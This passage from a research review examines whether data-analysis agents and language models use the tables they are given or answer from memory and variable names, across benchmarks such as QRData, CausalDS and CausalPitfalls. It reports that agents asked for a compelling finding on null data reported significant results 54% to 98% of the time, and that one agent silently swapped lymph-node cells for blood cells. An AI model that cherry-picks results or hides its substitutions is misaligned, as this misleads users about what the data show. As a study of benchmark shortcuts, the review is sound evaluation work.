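The filter doesn't account for guessing either. If five models guess independently on a question with two options, at least three of them will be right half the time. With four options, this happens about 10% of the time. The filter therefore discards some questions that models can only guess at without the data. It also keeps questions that two of the five models can answer without it. Its results depend on which five models were used, so someone would have to rerun it with newer models, which may have memorized more.

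On the version of QRData with faulty questions removed, all the models scored lower after the no-data filter, by up to about 21% in relative terms. Nie and colleagues correctly conclude that models can earn a sizeable part of the unfiltered score through shortcuts, but the drop doesn't show that these models did so. Questions that a model can answer without data are often easy with data as well, and removing the easiest questions lowers scores even for an agent that reads every file.

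The small open models lost the most. Nie and colleagues trained one of them, Qwen3-4B, on 2,000 worked examples whose code they had executed and checked. The trained version lost much less, which they take as a sign that it relied less on shortcuts. However, they generated the training examples from data files in QRData and DABStep, so the model may just have become familiar with some of the tables. Familiarity can't explain the whole improvement, because the model's accuracy also rose from 6.67% to 21.11% on the new biology tasks, which were not part of its training.

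### Remembered tables and remembered answers

A model may remember a public table without being able to answer questions about it. The recitation tests described earlier, in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reproduced the Titanic passenger list, measure memory of the rows. The no-data baseline measures whether a model can produce the answer without the data files.

To answer the passenger question, a model that had memorized the list would still have to filter it, count the remaining rows and find a median, all without running code on the file. It could type the remembered rows into its code, but a few errors among hundreds of rows would be enough to change the result. Several DAEval questions require similar calculations, which may be why accuracy fell so steeply there even though some of the tables are well known. The acupuncture question, however, needs only four numbers, which appear in a textbook.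 A model's success without the file therefore depends more on whether someone has published the answer than on whether the table is public.

One way benchmark designers can protect their tasks is to keep the answers secret. *DS-STAR* notes that developers submit their DABStep results to an official server, which scores them against hidden answers. A model can't have learned that answer key in training, although it may still guess or infer some answers.

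Another approach is to use recent data. For their harder prediction tasks, Nie and colleagues chose Kaggle competitions newer than those in an earlier benchmark, to make leaks less likely. But the oldest date from 2017, and only some are from 2024 or 2025. Most had ended and been widely discussed online well before the tested models finished training.

Their easier set includes the Titanic competition, in which the agent predicts which passengers survived. Historical records list the survivors, so a model could in principle remember the outcome for a named passenger. The rules for selecting competitions cover criteria such as file format, size and clarity, but not whether a model could remember the answers.

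The biology tasks raise the same concern, because some require the agent to reproduce a finding from a published paper. Experts checked that each task had a clear and correct answer, but this check can't show whether a model has memorized it. Memory seems to help little so far, since even with the data, the best of the 13 model configurations answered only 43.33% of these tasks correctly.

### Whether agents open the files they have

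An agent with a high no-data score may still use the data when it has it. The agent in the kiosk example could answer about 20 questions without the tables. When it has the tables, it may recall those answers or look them up, and it scores 70 either way. One has to examine its normal runs to find out which it does.

Nie and colleagues also examined normal runs, but sampled only failed ones, 50 for each of four models on each of two groups of tasks. In one of these, the agent had to compare gene expression in cells from blood and lung. It opened the file, found that no cells had the label "blood", and used cells from lymph nodes without mentioning the substitution. Human experts had chosen the spleen. The agent clearly looked at the data, and its mistake was an assumption that it could have raised with a person. Because the sample includes only failed runs, it cannot show how often shortcuts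 lead to correct answers.

More direct evidence comes from economics. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave agents the data from Card and Krueger's famous 1994 study of the minimum wage and fast-food employment, and asked them to find the most statistically compelling result. Current models almost certainly know the study's findings, so the agents had the opportunity to answer from memory.

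The study can test whether the data influenced what agents reported, which matters because an agent can open a file and then ignore it. Because the task calls for looking at the data, the study can't show how often agents would do so unprompted.

Gunsilius and colleagues have a way to test for one such influence, although they developed it for a different purpose, namely to correct for agents that choose an analysis because its result looks good. They rerun the agent on random parts of the data and observe whether it chooses the same analysis q again. The result of each analysis has a p-value, which is small when the result would be surprising if there were no real effect. If p* is the p-value that the agent originally reported, the selection multiplier is

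λ = Pr(agent chooses q, given that p ≤ p*) / Pr(agent chooses q)

λ is how many times as often an agent chooses an analysis when its result is significant as when it is not, so λ is 1 if the results have no influence on the choice. It was nearly 2 for GPT-6.1-Sol on the minimum-wage data and 2.42 for GPT-6-Luna on data about immigration and support for welfare. Both agents' choices evidently depended on the data, in a way that makes ordinary significance tests unreliable.

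Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same analysis on the minimum-wage data. It may have settled on a sound plan and kept to it, which is good practice. It may also have remembered Card and Krueger's method, which would not be a shortcut either, and λ cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

In another experiment, Gunsilius and colleagues used simulated data in which all the true effects were zero, so there was nothing to remember. They asked four frontier agents for a compelling finding, and the agents reported a significant one between 54% and 98% of the time. A single test chosen in advance would be significant only about 5% of the time. The agents had searched the data until they found a significant result, which is a serious fault but a different one from answering from memory.

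Au, Acherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents*, reached a seemingly opposite result for agents that build predictive models. They ran AIDE and ML-Master with GPT-5-mini on nine tasks involving tables. Both programs use a language model to write many versions of a solution and improve on the promising ones. According to an LLM judge, the agents never did exploratory data analysis on their own, meaning that they did not examine the data for patterns and problems before choosing a model.

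The two studies gave their agents different tasks. An agent must explore the data to find a compelling result, but it can train a predictive model without doing so. The agents in AIDE and ML-Master trained models on the data, but they had instructions to avoid exploratory analysis at every stage, whether drafting a solution, improving it or fixing errors. The result therefore reflects those instructions more than what GPT-5-mini would do without them. DSGym, by contrast, instructs agents to explore the data in prediction tasks.

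Au and colleagues suspected that the agents would make little use of an exploratory analysis even if they had one. To test this, they inserted a deliberately misleading analysis into the agents' context. Relying on it should have led the agents to choose worse columns and make worse predictions, but their scores hardly changed, and the differences were inconsistent and not statistically significant. In AIDE, the agent acknowledged the false analysis in 21% of cases, and the analysis affected its choice of columns in 5%.

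In 79% of these cases the agent did not acknowledge the false analysis at all, so most of them can't be explained by the agent checking the analysis against the data and rightly rejecting it. But the agents' instructions discouraged exploratory analysis, which gave them some reason to disregard one that appeared in their context. A fairer test would remove that instruction and insert accurate analyses as well as false ones, to see whether the agent uses the accurate ones and rejects the false ones.

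## Cause-and-effect questions answered from variable names

Causal questions are easier than most to answer from memory, because the variable names often suggest the answer. One item in the QRData benchmark (Liu et al., 2024) comes with a table of pain patients, with a row for each patient and a column for each diagnosis. The agent must decide which is more likely: headache causes groin pain, groin pain causes headache, or neither causes the other. It can make a fair guess without opening the file, just from knowing where the head and the groin are.

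The item is a small exercise in causal discovery, which means working out from data which variables influence which others. Researchers usually draw the result as a graph, with an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. Variable names can often suggest an arrow's direction, because people usually had opinions about headaches, smoking or rainfall long before anyone collected the data. A column's name is almost no help in working out its median, which depends on the numbers in the table.

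### How GPT-4 did on QRData

Of QRData's 411 questions, 269 are causal. Some of these ask for a number, such as the average effect of a treatment, but 200 ask how two named variables are related. Of those 200, 100 concern the pain patients, whose records are simulated, 50 concern proteins that pass signals inside cells, and 50 concern Arctic sea ice and the atmosphere. The answer key comes from the causal graph provided with each dataset.

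Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4 in several set-ups. In one, it received as much of the table as fitted into 3,500 tokens (words or parts of words) and had to reason in words, without writing code. In another, it received ten rows and wrote a single program whose output counted as the answer, so it could not revise its answer after seeing the result. With ReAct, a method that alternates reasoning and code, it could read each output before continuing and then answer in words.

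| Set-up | Statistical questions | Causal questions |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in words, truncated table | 24.6% | 42.8% |
| One program | 72.5% | 36.8% |
| ReAct, several steps | 69.0% | 51.3% |
| OpenAI's code interpreter, several steps | 78.9% | 46.8% |
| Random guessing | 15.0% | 27.2% |

Writing a program almost tripled GPT-4's accuracy on statistical questions but lowered it on causal ones, as would be expected if GPT-4 got many causal answers from the variable names. When it reasons in words, it can draw on what it knows about pain. A program normally returns a computed result, such as a comparison of two correlations, which may be a poor guide to the direction of causation. With ReAct, GPT-4 can use its knowledge again because it can read the program's result and reject it.

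The results by question format fit this reading. Between the first two set-ups, accuracy on numerical questions rose from 4.9% to 54.0%, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 57.3% to 46.0%. About four in five of the multiple-choice questions are about pairs of variables. Google's Gemini-Pro also got better at statistical questions and worse at causal ones when it had to write a program, though a small coding model from DeepSeek improved at both.

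This evidence does not prove that GPT-4 guessed from variable names. The drop on causal questions is 16 questions out of 269, which could be chance. A single program can also crash or return text that matches none of the options. GPT-4 could also have written a program that returned "C" without analyzing the data.

In a follow-up, Liu and colleagues tested this more directly by giving three models the multiple-choice causal questions without the data. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 50.7% to 60.0% and Gemini-Pro's from 45.4% to 48.8%, while random guessing would get 35.7%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell from 35.1% to 25.3%, so far below chance that the model probably often declined to choose. After the same correction for lucky guesses as before, GPT-4 could answer about 38% of the questions without the tables and 23% with them.

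In one case, using the data led GPT-4 to a wrong answer. The question was whether a pinched nerve root at one level of the spine on the right (R L5) causes one at another level on the left (L L1), the reverse, or neither. GPT-4 calculated that 0.75% of patients with the R L5 problem also had the L L1 problem, while 41.22% of those with the L L1 problem also had the R L5 problem, and concluded that L L1 causes R L5. But both percentages have the same numerator, the number of patients with both problems, so they differ only because the R L5 problem is about 55 times as common, which is not evidence that either causes the other. Without the data, GPT-4 reasoned that nerves on opposite sides and at different levels rarely affect each other, and correctly answered "neither".

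Liu and colleagues conclude that the models have causal knowledge from training but can hardly combine it with the data. The scores support this conclusion, but they are also evidence against GPT-4 simply guessing from the variable names. If it had ignored the tables, it would have scored about the same with them as without them. GPT-4 could answer many questions correctly from the names alone, but it often did not rely on them when it had data to analyse.

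It probably did not recite the answers from memory either. Liu and colleagues used a test called Min-K% Prob, which looks at the words in a text to which a model assigns the lowest probability. Text from the training data tends to contain few very unlikely words. The test indicated that QRData was unlikely to be in the training data of the GPT models or Llama-2, but it does not show how thoroughly that data covered nerves, proteins and sea ice. All of these models date from 2023 or early 2024, but Nie and colleagues found that newer ones can also answer part of QRData without its files.

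### Two directions that fit the same data

Some cause-and-effect questions cannot be answered from the table, however many rows it has. One should check for this before treating an answer based on variable names as a shortcut.

Suppose X and Y each follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.8. If X causes Y, the data might arise like this, where U and V are independent Gaussian noise:

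X = U, with Var(U) = 1

Y = 0.8X + V, with Var(V) = 0.36

These equations give the right variance and covariance:

Var(Y) = 0.8² × 1 + 0.36 = 0.64 + 0.36 = 1

Cov(X, Y) = 0.8 × Var(X) = 0.8

Now suppose that Y causes X, and let U′ and V′ be independent Gaussian noise:

Y = U′, with Var(U′) = 1

X = 0.8Y + V′, with Var(V′) = 0.36

By the same arithmetic, Var(X) = 0.64 + 0.36 = 1 and Cov(X, Y) = 0.8. The means, variances and covariance determine a joint Gaussian distribution, so the two explanations predict the same distribution of data, and collecting more rows would not help tell them apart.

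Mohsin, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Semantic Priors Enter Partially-Identified Causal Discovery?*, give a reverse model of this kind for any non-zero coefficient. They also show that if a method looks only at the data and answers "X causes Y" with probability q, it is wrong with probability 1 − q when X is the cause and with probability q when Y is. At least one of these is 50% or more, so no such method can beat a coin flip in both cases.

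A third variable missing from the table could also produce the correlation. If Z has variance 1, and X and Y each equal √0.8 × Z plus separate noise of variance 0.2, the variances are again 1 and the covariance 0.8. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) discusses a real example with almost the same correlation, 0.791, between countries' chocolate consumption and their number of Nobel laureates per head. National wealth is a more plausible explanation than chocolate, but people know that from general knowledge, not from the two columns.

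Further columns can help determine the direction of cause and effect. Suppose X affects a third variable, Z, which affects Y. Then X and Y are correlated overall but not among rows with the same Z. The same is true if Z causes both X and Y, so the data cannot distinguish these two cases. But if X and Y independently cause Z, they are uncorrelated overall and become correlated among rows with the same Z. For example, an empty tank and a flat battery can each stop a car from starting. Among cars that won't start, those with a full tank are more likely to have a flat battery. Discovery algorithms such as PC search for this pattern and leave some links without a direction when they don't find enough of it. PC assumes that no common cause is missing from the table.

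Non-Gaussian noise can reveal which column is the cause even when there are only two. Let X be equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1, and let Y be X plus noise that is equally likely to take any value from −0.5 to 0.5. Whatever X is, Y varies over a range of width 1. But the range of X depends on Y. If Y is 0, X can be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5, but if Y is 1.4, X must be between 0.9 and 1. A method that assumes the noise doesn't depend on the cause will therefore identify X as the cause.

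An experiment settles the question more directly. If someone sets X to 2 in the Gaussian example, Y will average 1.6 if X causes Y, but will still average 0 if Y causes X. Roy and Parbhoo (2026) apply the same reasoning to three variables in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*. Changing X affects Y if X acts on Y through Z, but not if Z causes both X and Y.

The pain table records only whether each patient has each diagnosis, and the headache and groin pain columns alone are not enough to determine the direction of cause and effect between them. Using the other columns as well might make this possible, but the problem is hard even for people. Graduate students who had taken relevant courses averaged 68.8% on a sample of the causal questions, and 71% of all their errors were in causal discovery.

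Some causal questions therefore require outside knowledge, and an analyst can legitimately use it when the data don't determine the direction of a causal link. Using it is wrong when the task is to report what the data show, or when the data contradict it. QRData is unclear about which kind of task it sets. The pain items are about which relationship is "more likely", which seems to allow any kind of knowledge, but the instructions are to use the provided data.

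### Famous networks and the charge of memorisation

Researchers disagree about whether language models are a good source of causal knowledge. Much of the early optimism came from results on causal graphs in bnlearn, a public collection. The best known is Asia, an eight-variable network in which a visit to Asia raises the risk of tuberculosis, and smoking raises the risk of lung cancer. On graphs like this, methods that only query a language model appeared to beat algorithms that analyse data.

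Zečević and colleagues conjecture that language models which answer causal questions correctly are reciting causal claims from their training text, and call such models "causal parrots". Observations cannot settle causal questions without causal assumptions, according to a theorem in causal inference, but training text also contains causal claims. For example, a model can learn from Wikipedia that temperature falls with altitude, which a physicist can infer from measurements. Because some claims in the text are false, a model that recites them will sometimes be wrong.

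An answer based only on variable names can be correct and useful. But a model would give the same answer for any table with those column names, which is a serious drawback if the test is meant to measure whether an agent can learn from data.

*Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models had memorised the networks themselves. The researchers gave GPT-4 a network's name and list of variables, asked for the arrows, and scored the answers by F1, which combines precision and recall as Ask-F1 does. GPT-4 scored a perfect 1.00 on Asia and two other small networks, but only 0.36 to 0.49 on three larger ones.

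Those perfect scores are weaker evidence of memorisation than they look, since a model that sees "smoking" and "lung cancer" in a list can infer that one causes the other. Stronger evidence is that GPT-4 could name every variable in some networks, including the large medical network Alarm, from the title alone. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) reports that gpt-5-nano recited the Asia network with only one intermediate variable missing, but returned an empty list for Alarm. Memorisation therefore varies a good deal between networks.

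Srivastava and colleagues call for new benchmarks built from recent research, and assembled four graphs published after the training cut-offs of the models they tested. On one of these, an Alzheimer's disease graph with 11 variables, a method that relied only on a language model scored 0.54, compared with 0.93 on the Asia graph. Memory is one possible reason for the difference, but the Alzheimer's graph is also harder. It includes every arrow that at least two of five experts agreed on, and the experts disagreed widely. A model with sound medical knowledge and no memory of either graph would probably still do better on Asia.

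*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) found that models were no better at causal reasoning when a text was in The Pile, a public collection of training data. But it also notes that models need more than 100 repetitions to memorise a text reliably. An ordinary sentence in The Pile may not be repeated that often, but a textbook example like Asia easily could be.

### The case for and against models as a source of priors

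Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* that a language model should play no part in deciding whether an arrow in a causal graph exists or which way it points. One reason they give is that a language model predicts each word from all the words before it, while a causal graph relates each variable only to its direct causes. Suppose rain wets the ground, and people walk carefully because the ground is wet. Once the ground is known to be wet, rain gives no further information about how people walk, but a language model still takes the word "rain" into account.

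This argument is not very convincing. Any probability distribution can be written as a product in which each term depends on all the earlier ones, so the way a model generates text doesn't limit which causal facts it can learn.

Their objection to priors is stronger. A prior is a belief held before seeing the data, and many hybrid methods add the model's beliefs to a score for how well a graph G fits the data D:

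score(G) = log P(D | G) − (k/2) log N + prior(G)

Here k is the number of parameters in the graph's model and N is the number of rows. Wu and colleagues object that prior(G) is usually not a real probability and may be far too large or too small relative to the other terms. This criticism is fair for careless methods, but adding the logarithm of a proper prior probability is standard Bayesian practice.

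The problem is more serious in the Gaussian example, where both directions fit the data equally well and have the same number of parameters. The first two terms are therefore the same for both directions at any N. The model's prior alone decides the direction, so if that prior is wrong, adding rows will not correct the error.

Wu and colleagues would let a language model guide the search for a good graph, as long as a statistical score determines the choice. This protects against arrows that fit the data badly. But when two directions have equal scores and the algorithm must return a single graph, the model's suggestion may still determine the direction. Wu and colleagues also show that some prompts inflate the results of earlier methods by including parts of the correct answer.

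Roy and Parbhoo also want to take the choice of graph away from the model. In their system, the model answers yes-or-no questions about what would change if someone altered a variable, and a separate calculation combines the answers to choose a graph. But the answers come from the model, not from real experiments, so they are only as good as its reasoning.

*DMCD* (2026) defends priors by pointing out that human experts also rely on what they know about the variables to narrow down the plausible graphs before they turn to the data. In its system, a language model drafts a graph from descriptions of the variables, and statistical tests then check the draft. *CauScientist* (2026) has a model propose changes to a graph and uses a statistical score to accept or reject them, though its benefit shrinks when the variables have no meaningful names. That score is of the kind shown above, so it cannot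 catch a reversed arrow when both directions fit equally well.

There is some evidence that the combination works. Srivastava and colleagues forced the PC algorithm to keep the links that a language model had proposed. On their simulated non-linear data, this produced the following F1 scores:

| Graph | PC alone | Language model alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19, respiratory | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
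| Alzheimer's | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Swedish bus delays | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.67 |

No method scored above 0.07 on the fourth graph, which has 63 variables. The other three results suggest that relying on the model leads to different errors than relying on the data. But the answer keys also come from experts' beliefs, so a model that has learned from the same medical literature can match the experts whether they are right or wrong.

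Batool, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution*, give the language model a smaller role. Their method keeps the arrows on which the model and the data-driven algorithm agree, and scores the disputed ones by statistical fit and by how consistently the model supports them when asked repeatedly. They report results on the Sachs network of cell proteins separately because their language model showed signs of having seen it. The 50 protein questions in QRData come from the same dataset, so a clean result for 2023 models does not guarantee that later models haven't seen the data.

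Mohsin and colleagues ran the most careful test of what the names contribute. They had Claude Opus 4.5 choose directions for the links that an algorithm had left undirected, then compared its choices with coin flips. This baseline matters because even coin flips improve the usual score over leaving the links undirected. Averaged over five networks, the model's choices scored 0.083 higher than coin flips, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.146.

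Claude's accuracy fell when Mohsin and colleagues hid the benchmark's name, and fell much more when they attached the variable names to the wrong variables. Claude therefore seems to have relied more on what the names mean than on recognising the benchmark. But memory may still have helped, because the five networks include Asia, Sachs and Alarm, and a model could recognise a network from its variables alone.

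A user can't judge how far to trust a particular arrow just from knowing that the model does better than a coin flip. Mohsin and colleagues tried to guarantee that on average no more than 10% of the accepted arrows on a network would be wrong. They had ten networks, but the method they tested requires at least 205 independent ones for calibration, even if the model makes no mistakes on them.

### How far names shift a model's judgement

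If outside knowledge is acceptable until the data contradict it, the important question is whether a model then stops relying on it. Three papers from 2026 are relevant to this question, although none tests agents that analyse files.

In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, Yanjie He (2026) asked four models about 40 published findings on the effects of policies. Some are counter-intuitive, such as that fining parents who collect their children late from daycare increases lateness. When models had to predict the direction of an effect, asking them to reason step by step raised accuracy by 26.7 percentage points on intuitive findings but by only 13.8 points on counter-intuitive ones. But overall accuracy was almost the same for both groups, at 68.2% and 69%. GPT-5.2 got 94.5% of the counter-intuitive cases right, so intuition evidently doesn't mislead the best models very often.

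The same experiment provides some evidence that the models weren't simply reciting findings. If they were, they should have done better on frequently cited ones, but how often a finding was cited had no detectable relation to accuracy. The daycare study is very widely cited, yet the models were right about it only 39% of the time. This evidence is limited because all 40 findings were prominent enough to be in the training data.

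In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) told more than 20 models that two factors independently cause a third and asked for probabilities. The factors had familiar names, such as interest rates, in one version and random strings of characters in the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned in nearly the same way in both versions, while the reasoning of smaller and older models changed more. Strong models can evidently reason without help from names when given the causal structure, but this study did not require them to find that structure in data.

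Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*, come closest to comparing the influence of variable names with that of data. They asked five models to predict a number from example rows. With five examples, correct variable names raised the median R², a measure of predictive accuracy, by 0.343, but names attached to the wrong columns raised it by only 0.046. With 100 examples, correct names added just 0.04, because the models could learn most of the relationship from the rows.

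In further tasks, Ma and colleagues made two inputs equal in every example, so the rows could not show which input played which role. For instance, if mass and speed were always equal in a table of kinetic energies, nobody could tell from the numbers which one the formula squares. The models relied on the names, and swapping the two names reversed their predictions. As Ma and colleagues replaced examples with ones that contradicted the names, the predictions shifted gradually towards what the new examples showed. For four of the five models, this shift was consistent with Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising a belief in light of evidence.

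A good analyst would treat background knowledge this way. But it works only if the data can show that the direction suggested by the names is wrong, and in the Gaussian example they never can. A model that started with the wrong direction there would have no reason to revise it without another relevant column or the result of an experiment.

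## Causal questions about invented data

A researcher needs to know the true causal effect to judge whether an agent has estimated it correctly. In real data, the true effect is usually unknown, and if a published study gives an estimate, the model may have read that study. Some benchmarks avoid both problems by inventing the data. The designer decides which variables affect which others, generates a table from those relationships, and hides the true effect from the agent.

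### A kiosk with a known causal effect

The designer starts from a structural causal model, which consists of a causal graph and an equation for each variable. The equation gives the variable's value from its direct causes and some random noise. Suppose each row of a table describes one day at the kiosk. W is 1 on warm days, X is 1 on days when the owner charges extra for ice cream, and Y is the number of portions sold:

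W = 1 with probability 0.5

X = 1 with probability 0.8 if W = 1, and 0.2 if W = 0

Y = 30 + 50W − 10X + U

U is noise that averages zero. For each day, a program draws W, then X, then Y. A typical 100 days might look like this:

| | Extra charge | Usual price |
|---|---|---|
| Warm days | 40 days, average 70 portions | 10 days, average 80 portions |
| Cold days | 10 days, average 20 portions | 40 days, average 30 portions |
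| All days | 50 days, average 60 portions | 50 days, average 40 portions |

Over all days, the kiosk sells 20 more portions when it charges extra. But it sells 10 fewer on warm days and 10 fewer on cold days. The owner mostly charges extra in warm weather, when people buy more ice cream anyway. Weather is therefore a confounder, a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome.

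The true effect is what would happen if someone set the price regardless of the weather. This intervention, written do(X = 1), replaces the second equation with X = 1 and leaves the others alone:

E[Y | do(X = 1)] = 30 + 50 × 0.5 − 10 = 45

E[Y | do(X = 0)] = 30 + 50 × 0.5 = 55

The difference, −10, is the average treatment effect. An agent that receives the table and a short story about the kiosk can find it by comparing days with the same weather. The agent could also guess the sign without opening the table, because people usually buy less when prices rise, but it would be unlikely to guess the number.

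If the designer deletes the weather column, a model in which the extra charge really adds 20 portions would fit the remaining two variables just as well. The effect is then not identifiable, and the agent should abstain by replying that the question cannot be answered from the data.

### How CausalDS builds a scene

In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) built 953 such worlds, which they call scenes. A program assembles each scene's graph from small standard patterns, such as a chain or a confounder, and samples an equation for every variable. A language model then gives the variables realistic names, some taken from CauseNet, a collection of causal claims extracted from the web.

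An auditing step rejects names that make an arrow in the graph implausible or suggest an arrow that the graph lacks. The language model then writes a story, and a further check compares it with the graph. As an independent test, Leban and colleagues had twelve models reconstruct graphs from the stories alone. The models reconstructed the graph perfectly in 606 of 612 attempts.

Many scenes also have imperfect measurements. For instance, instead of the weather column, the kiosk table might hold readings from several unreliable thermometers, with the true weather recorded for only a few rows. The agent has to work out how the readings relate to the weather before adjusting for the weather. This makes the effect harder to estimate but doesn't change whether it is identifiable.

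### Results for five abilities

The benchmark scores five abilities: reasoning about the causal graph, analysing the data, stating uncertainty, abstaining, and using tools. Twelve models took each of two exams three times, working as agents in a sandbox without internet access. One exam has 100 tasks in a mix based partly on real causal studies, and the other has 200 harder tasks, most with very noisy measurements.

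The pass rate is the share of discrete answers, such as yes, no or a sign, that match the truth. A decision to abstain counts as a discrete answer. For numerical answers, the error is

|estimate − truth| / (1 + |truth|)

If an agent estimated the kiosk's effect as −12, its error would be 2/11, or 0.18.

The harder exam has five families of questions. Identification questions ask whether an effect can be computed from the data, and how. Effect questions ask for the average treatment effect, and bias questions ask which columns the analysis must not adjust for. Counterfactual questions ask for the effect on the cases that received the treatment, such as the days when the kiosk charged extra. Mediation questions split an effect into a direct part and a part that works through another variable. The table lists the models in order of overall pass rate, with each model's pass rate for each family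 and its median error over all numerical answers.

| Model | Identification | Effect | Bias | Counterfactual | Mediation | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 100% | 81.3% | 84.8% | 0.155 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 88.2% | 86.4% | 66.7% | 85.5% | 88.9% | 0.125 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 92.2% | 87.4% | 61.1% | 85.1% | 74.8% | 0.140 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 88.2% | 72.9% | 44.4% | 81.0% | 84.8% | 0.213 |
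| GLM 5.3 | 86.7% | 66.1% | 50.0% | 75.5% | 68.9% | 0.121 |
| K2-MoVA 36B-A4B | 84.6% | 68.9% | 22.2% | 77.2% | 66.4% | 0.172 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.5% | 79.3% | 72.2% | 56.3% | 63.7% | 0.437 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.1% | 45.2% | 50.0% | 67.2% | 67.6% | 0.275 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.2% | 35.9% | 61.1% | 63.5% | 88.4% | 0.232 |
| Kimi K3 | 78.8% | 40.3% | 16.7% | 70.6% | 88.4% | 0.221 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 76.8% | 33.0% | 38.9% | 62.5% | 73.1% | 0.375 |
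| Gemma 4 26B | 57.6% | 34.7% | 27.8% | 46.6% | 77.9% | 1.022 |

The pass rates for effect and bias questions cover only tasks in which abstaining was correct or the agent abstained. They therefore measure the decision to abstain, on which the models differ most. On the easier exam, Claude Opus 4.8 got all the other discrete questions right but only 60.4% of these questions.

The easier exam also includes simpler families of questions. Every model correctly answered all the discrete questions about associations between variables, and ten of the twelve did the same on questions about selection effects. The models also performed similarly on prediction tasks, with median errors between 0.49 and 0.67.

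Noise affected the estimates much more than the decisions. On the harder exam, median errors were five to fifteen times as large at the highest noise level as at the lowest. Few of these errors came from failing to read the files. Leban and colleagues examined the trajectories of eight leading models and found that in 99.5% of the runs with a materially wrong numerical answer, the agent had read the rows with the true values.

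Every model was worst at estimating uncertainty. The agents' 95% intervals contained the true effect only 39% of the time. In nearly three quarters of the misses, the estimate was close to the true effect but the interval was too narrow. Problems with tools caused only about 5% of all failures.

### What the plausible stories leave untested

CausalDS uses a program to generate new scenes, so no model can have memorised the effects in them. The equations have random coefficients, which make the size of an effect nearly impossible to guess, so an accurate estimate is good evidence that the agent used the table. However, CausalDS does not measure how much agents rely on what they already believe about the variables.

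Measuring that would require some stories that suggest the wrong answer, but the audit removes implausible stories. The graph questions can't measure it either, because each story states the causal links outright, so an agent could recover the graph just by reading carefully.

Leban and colleagues ran a check in which they changed only the story and the variable names. The results were stable, so performance doesn't depend on the particular cause-and-effect pairs taken from CauseNet. The check didn't test what an agent would do if the names suggested one answer and the data supported the opposite.

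Some scenes may contain such conflicts by accident. The checks compare the story with the graph's arrows but not with the signs of the effects, and some equations have coefficients with random signs. Irrigation could therefore increase soil erosion in the story but decrease it in the table. The agents gave the wrong sign in 232 answers across the two exams. Comparing error rates between scenes where the story and table agree and scenes where they disagree would indicate whether belief played a part, although noisy measurements can also reverse an estimated sign.

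### When computing from the data helps

*Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced CausalPitfalls, a benchmark of common mistakes in causal analysis. It has 15 challenges, each with five questions and five simulated datasets. The first challenge is Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison reverses once the analyst separates the groups, as in the kiosk table. In one dataset, a drug seems to help patients overall but harms both the young and the old.

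The five questions in a challenge give progressively fewer hints. The easiest names the confounder and mentions Simpson's paradox, while the hardest just asks whether the treatment affects the outcome.

Du and colleagues tested ten models in two ways. With direct prompting, the model received the raw data and had to answer without code. With code-assisted prompting, it saw the column names and ten rows, wrote a program, and interpreted the output. GPT-4o graded the answers against a list of requirements, and the score is the percentage of available points. Three doctoral students in statistics also graded 150 of the answers, and their scores differed from GPT-4o's by 11% of the available points on average.

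| Model | Direct | Code-assisted |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 40.7% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.2% | 37.3% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 32.4% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.4% | 31.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.2% | 29.4% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 17.0% | 20.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.8% | 19.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 13.7% | 13.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.9% | 12.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 14.4% | 7.7% |

Du and colleagues' results are more mixed than their summary, which says that code brought substantial gains on every task. With code, the average score across the language models rose from 11% to 36% on questions about whether one variable changes the effect of another, and from 18% to 35% on whether an effect changes over time. In both cases, a program can fit the relevant statistical model and print the answer. On Simpson's paradox, GPT-4.1's score rose from 26% to 62%.

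However, average scores fell on estimating an effect (from 43% to 35%) and on handling a confounder in a mediation analysis (from 51% to 41%). Programs failed most often in the categories that contain these two challenges. When the weakest models got one chance to fix a crashed program, their overall scores recovered to at least the level of direct prompting.

An answer can reach the right conclusion and still score low, because full marks on effect estimation also require it to name the quantity it estimates, check the method's assumptions and discuss its limitations, all within 1,000 tokens. These requirements may be one reason scores fell so steeply without hints. With code, o4-mini scored 57% on the easiest questions and 33% on the hardest.

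The simulated drug data can't distinguish careless analysis from reliance on belief either. Someone who expects medicines to work and someone who makes only the raw comparison would both conclude that the drug helps. Du and colleagues separated the two explanations in an example outside the 75 questions. They simulated the effect of a drink on health, with 200 people in each dataset, and called the drink either HealthPlus or UltraSugar. The name had no effect on the simulated health outcomes.

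| Name of the drink | Effect in the data | GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthPlus | Beneficial | Beneficial | Beneficial |
| UltraSugar | Beneficial | Harmful | Beneficial |
| HealthPlus | Harmful | Beneficial | Beneficial |
| UltraSugar | Harmful | Harmful | Beneficial |

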